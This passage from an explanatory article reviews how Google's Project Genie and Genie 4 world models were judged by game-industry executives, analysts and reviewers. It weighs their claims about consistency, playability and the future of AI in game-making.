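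Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn over many years, so investors could accept everything Peters wrote about the January version and still sell. Jonathan Lai, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, nonetheless thought most investors had misunderstood the launch. He told mobilegamer.biz's readers, in effect, that traditional games need what happens next to be predictable, whereas a world model infers each frame as it goes. The analyst Joost van Dreunen argued that content, not the underlying technology, decides which games companies win. He thought Take-Two's shares had fallen because investors hadn't worked out who would gain or lose from cheaper game-making.

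Asked about Genie on Take-Two's earnings call a few days later, company president Karl Slatoff said, "Genie is not a game engine." GamingOnLinux's longer transcript shows that he thought the two were too far apart to compare. To him, Genie looked more like "procedurally generated interactive video". He called the technology exciting and said it might help with world creation, which he described as a very small part of Take-Two's work. He didn't think AI could capture a game's story, mission structure or the player's emotional connection to it.

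Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, said Project Genie's output was unsuitable on its own for games that need "consistent, repeatable player experiences". For example, if a designer hides a key behind a waterfall, a game engine puts it there every time. If a world model did so 95% of the time, 50,000 out of a million players would have a puzzle they couldn't solve.

Bromberg expected Unity to benefit because developers could feed world models' output into its engine and turn it into a controllable simulation. With the January app, they would first have needed a way to turn a video into objects and rules.

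Slatoff and Bromberg both had shareholders to reassure, which is a reason to be cautious about their confidence in the future. Their descriptions of the January version are more reliable, because they match what Peters found and what Moufarek said in March. Neither man rejected generative AI. Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, said on the same call that the company had hundreds of AI pilots and implementations under way. Many game developers were more hostile, and half thought generative AI was bad for the industry, according to Peters's column.

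### Verdicts since January

In June 2026, Project Genie won a prize at Cannes Lions, a festival for advertising and other commercial creative work. The prize is compatible with Peters's view that the app was a poor game, because judges at such a festival can reward an original idea or impressive work without considering whether anyone would want to play for an hour.

Genie 4 has sound, which fully resolves one of his complaints, and its real-time editing gives people more to do. A user bored with an empty field can now ask for a storm or a stranger to talk to, but a new character doesn't add a goal or a score unless the model can also keep track of one.

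Peters had not tried Genie 4 when he covered its announcement. Eric Hal Schwartz called it "an extraordinary piece of technology" in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, but his article appeared on 31 October, when only selected testers had access. He mainly disputed Google's claim that such worlds are a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Rivas and Kumar announced the model's arrival in the app on 18 November. By early December, no press test as detailed as Peters's or Bellan's seems to have followed, so the January verdicts on goals and playability still need a proper retest.

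Google now suggests using Genie 4 for early game prototypes and for planning film scenes before a shoot, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), a summary of The Verge's report on the October announcement. A prototype doesn't have to be fun for long, and a director planning a shot doesn't need a game score, so reviewers who test the new model for these uses may be kinder to it than Peters was to Genie 3, even if it still makes poor games.
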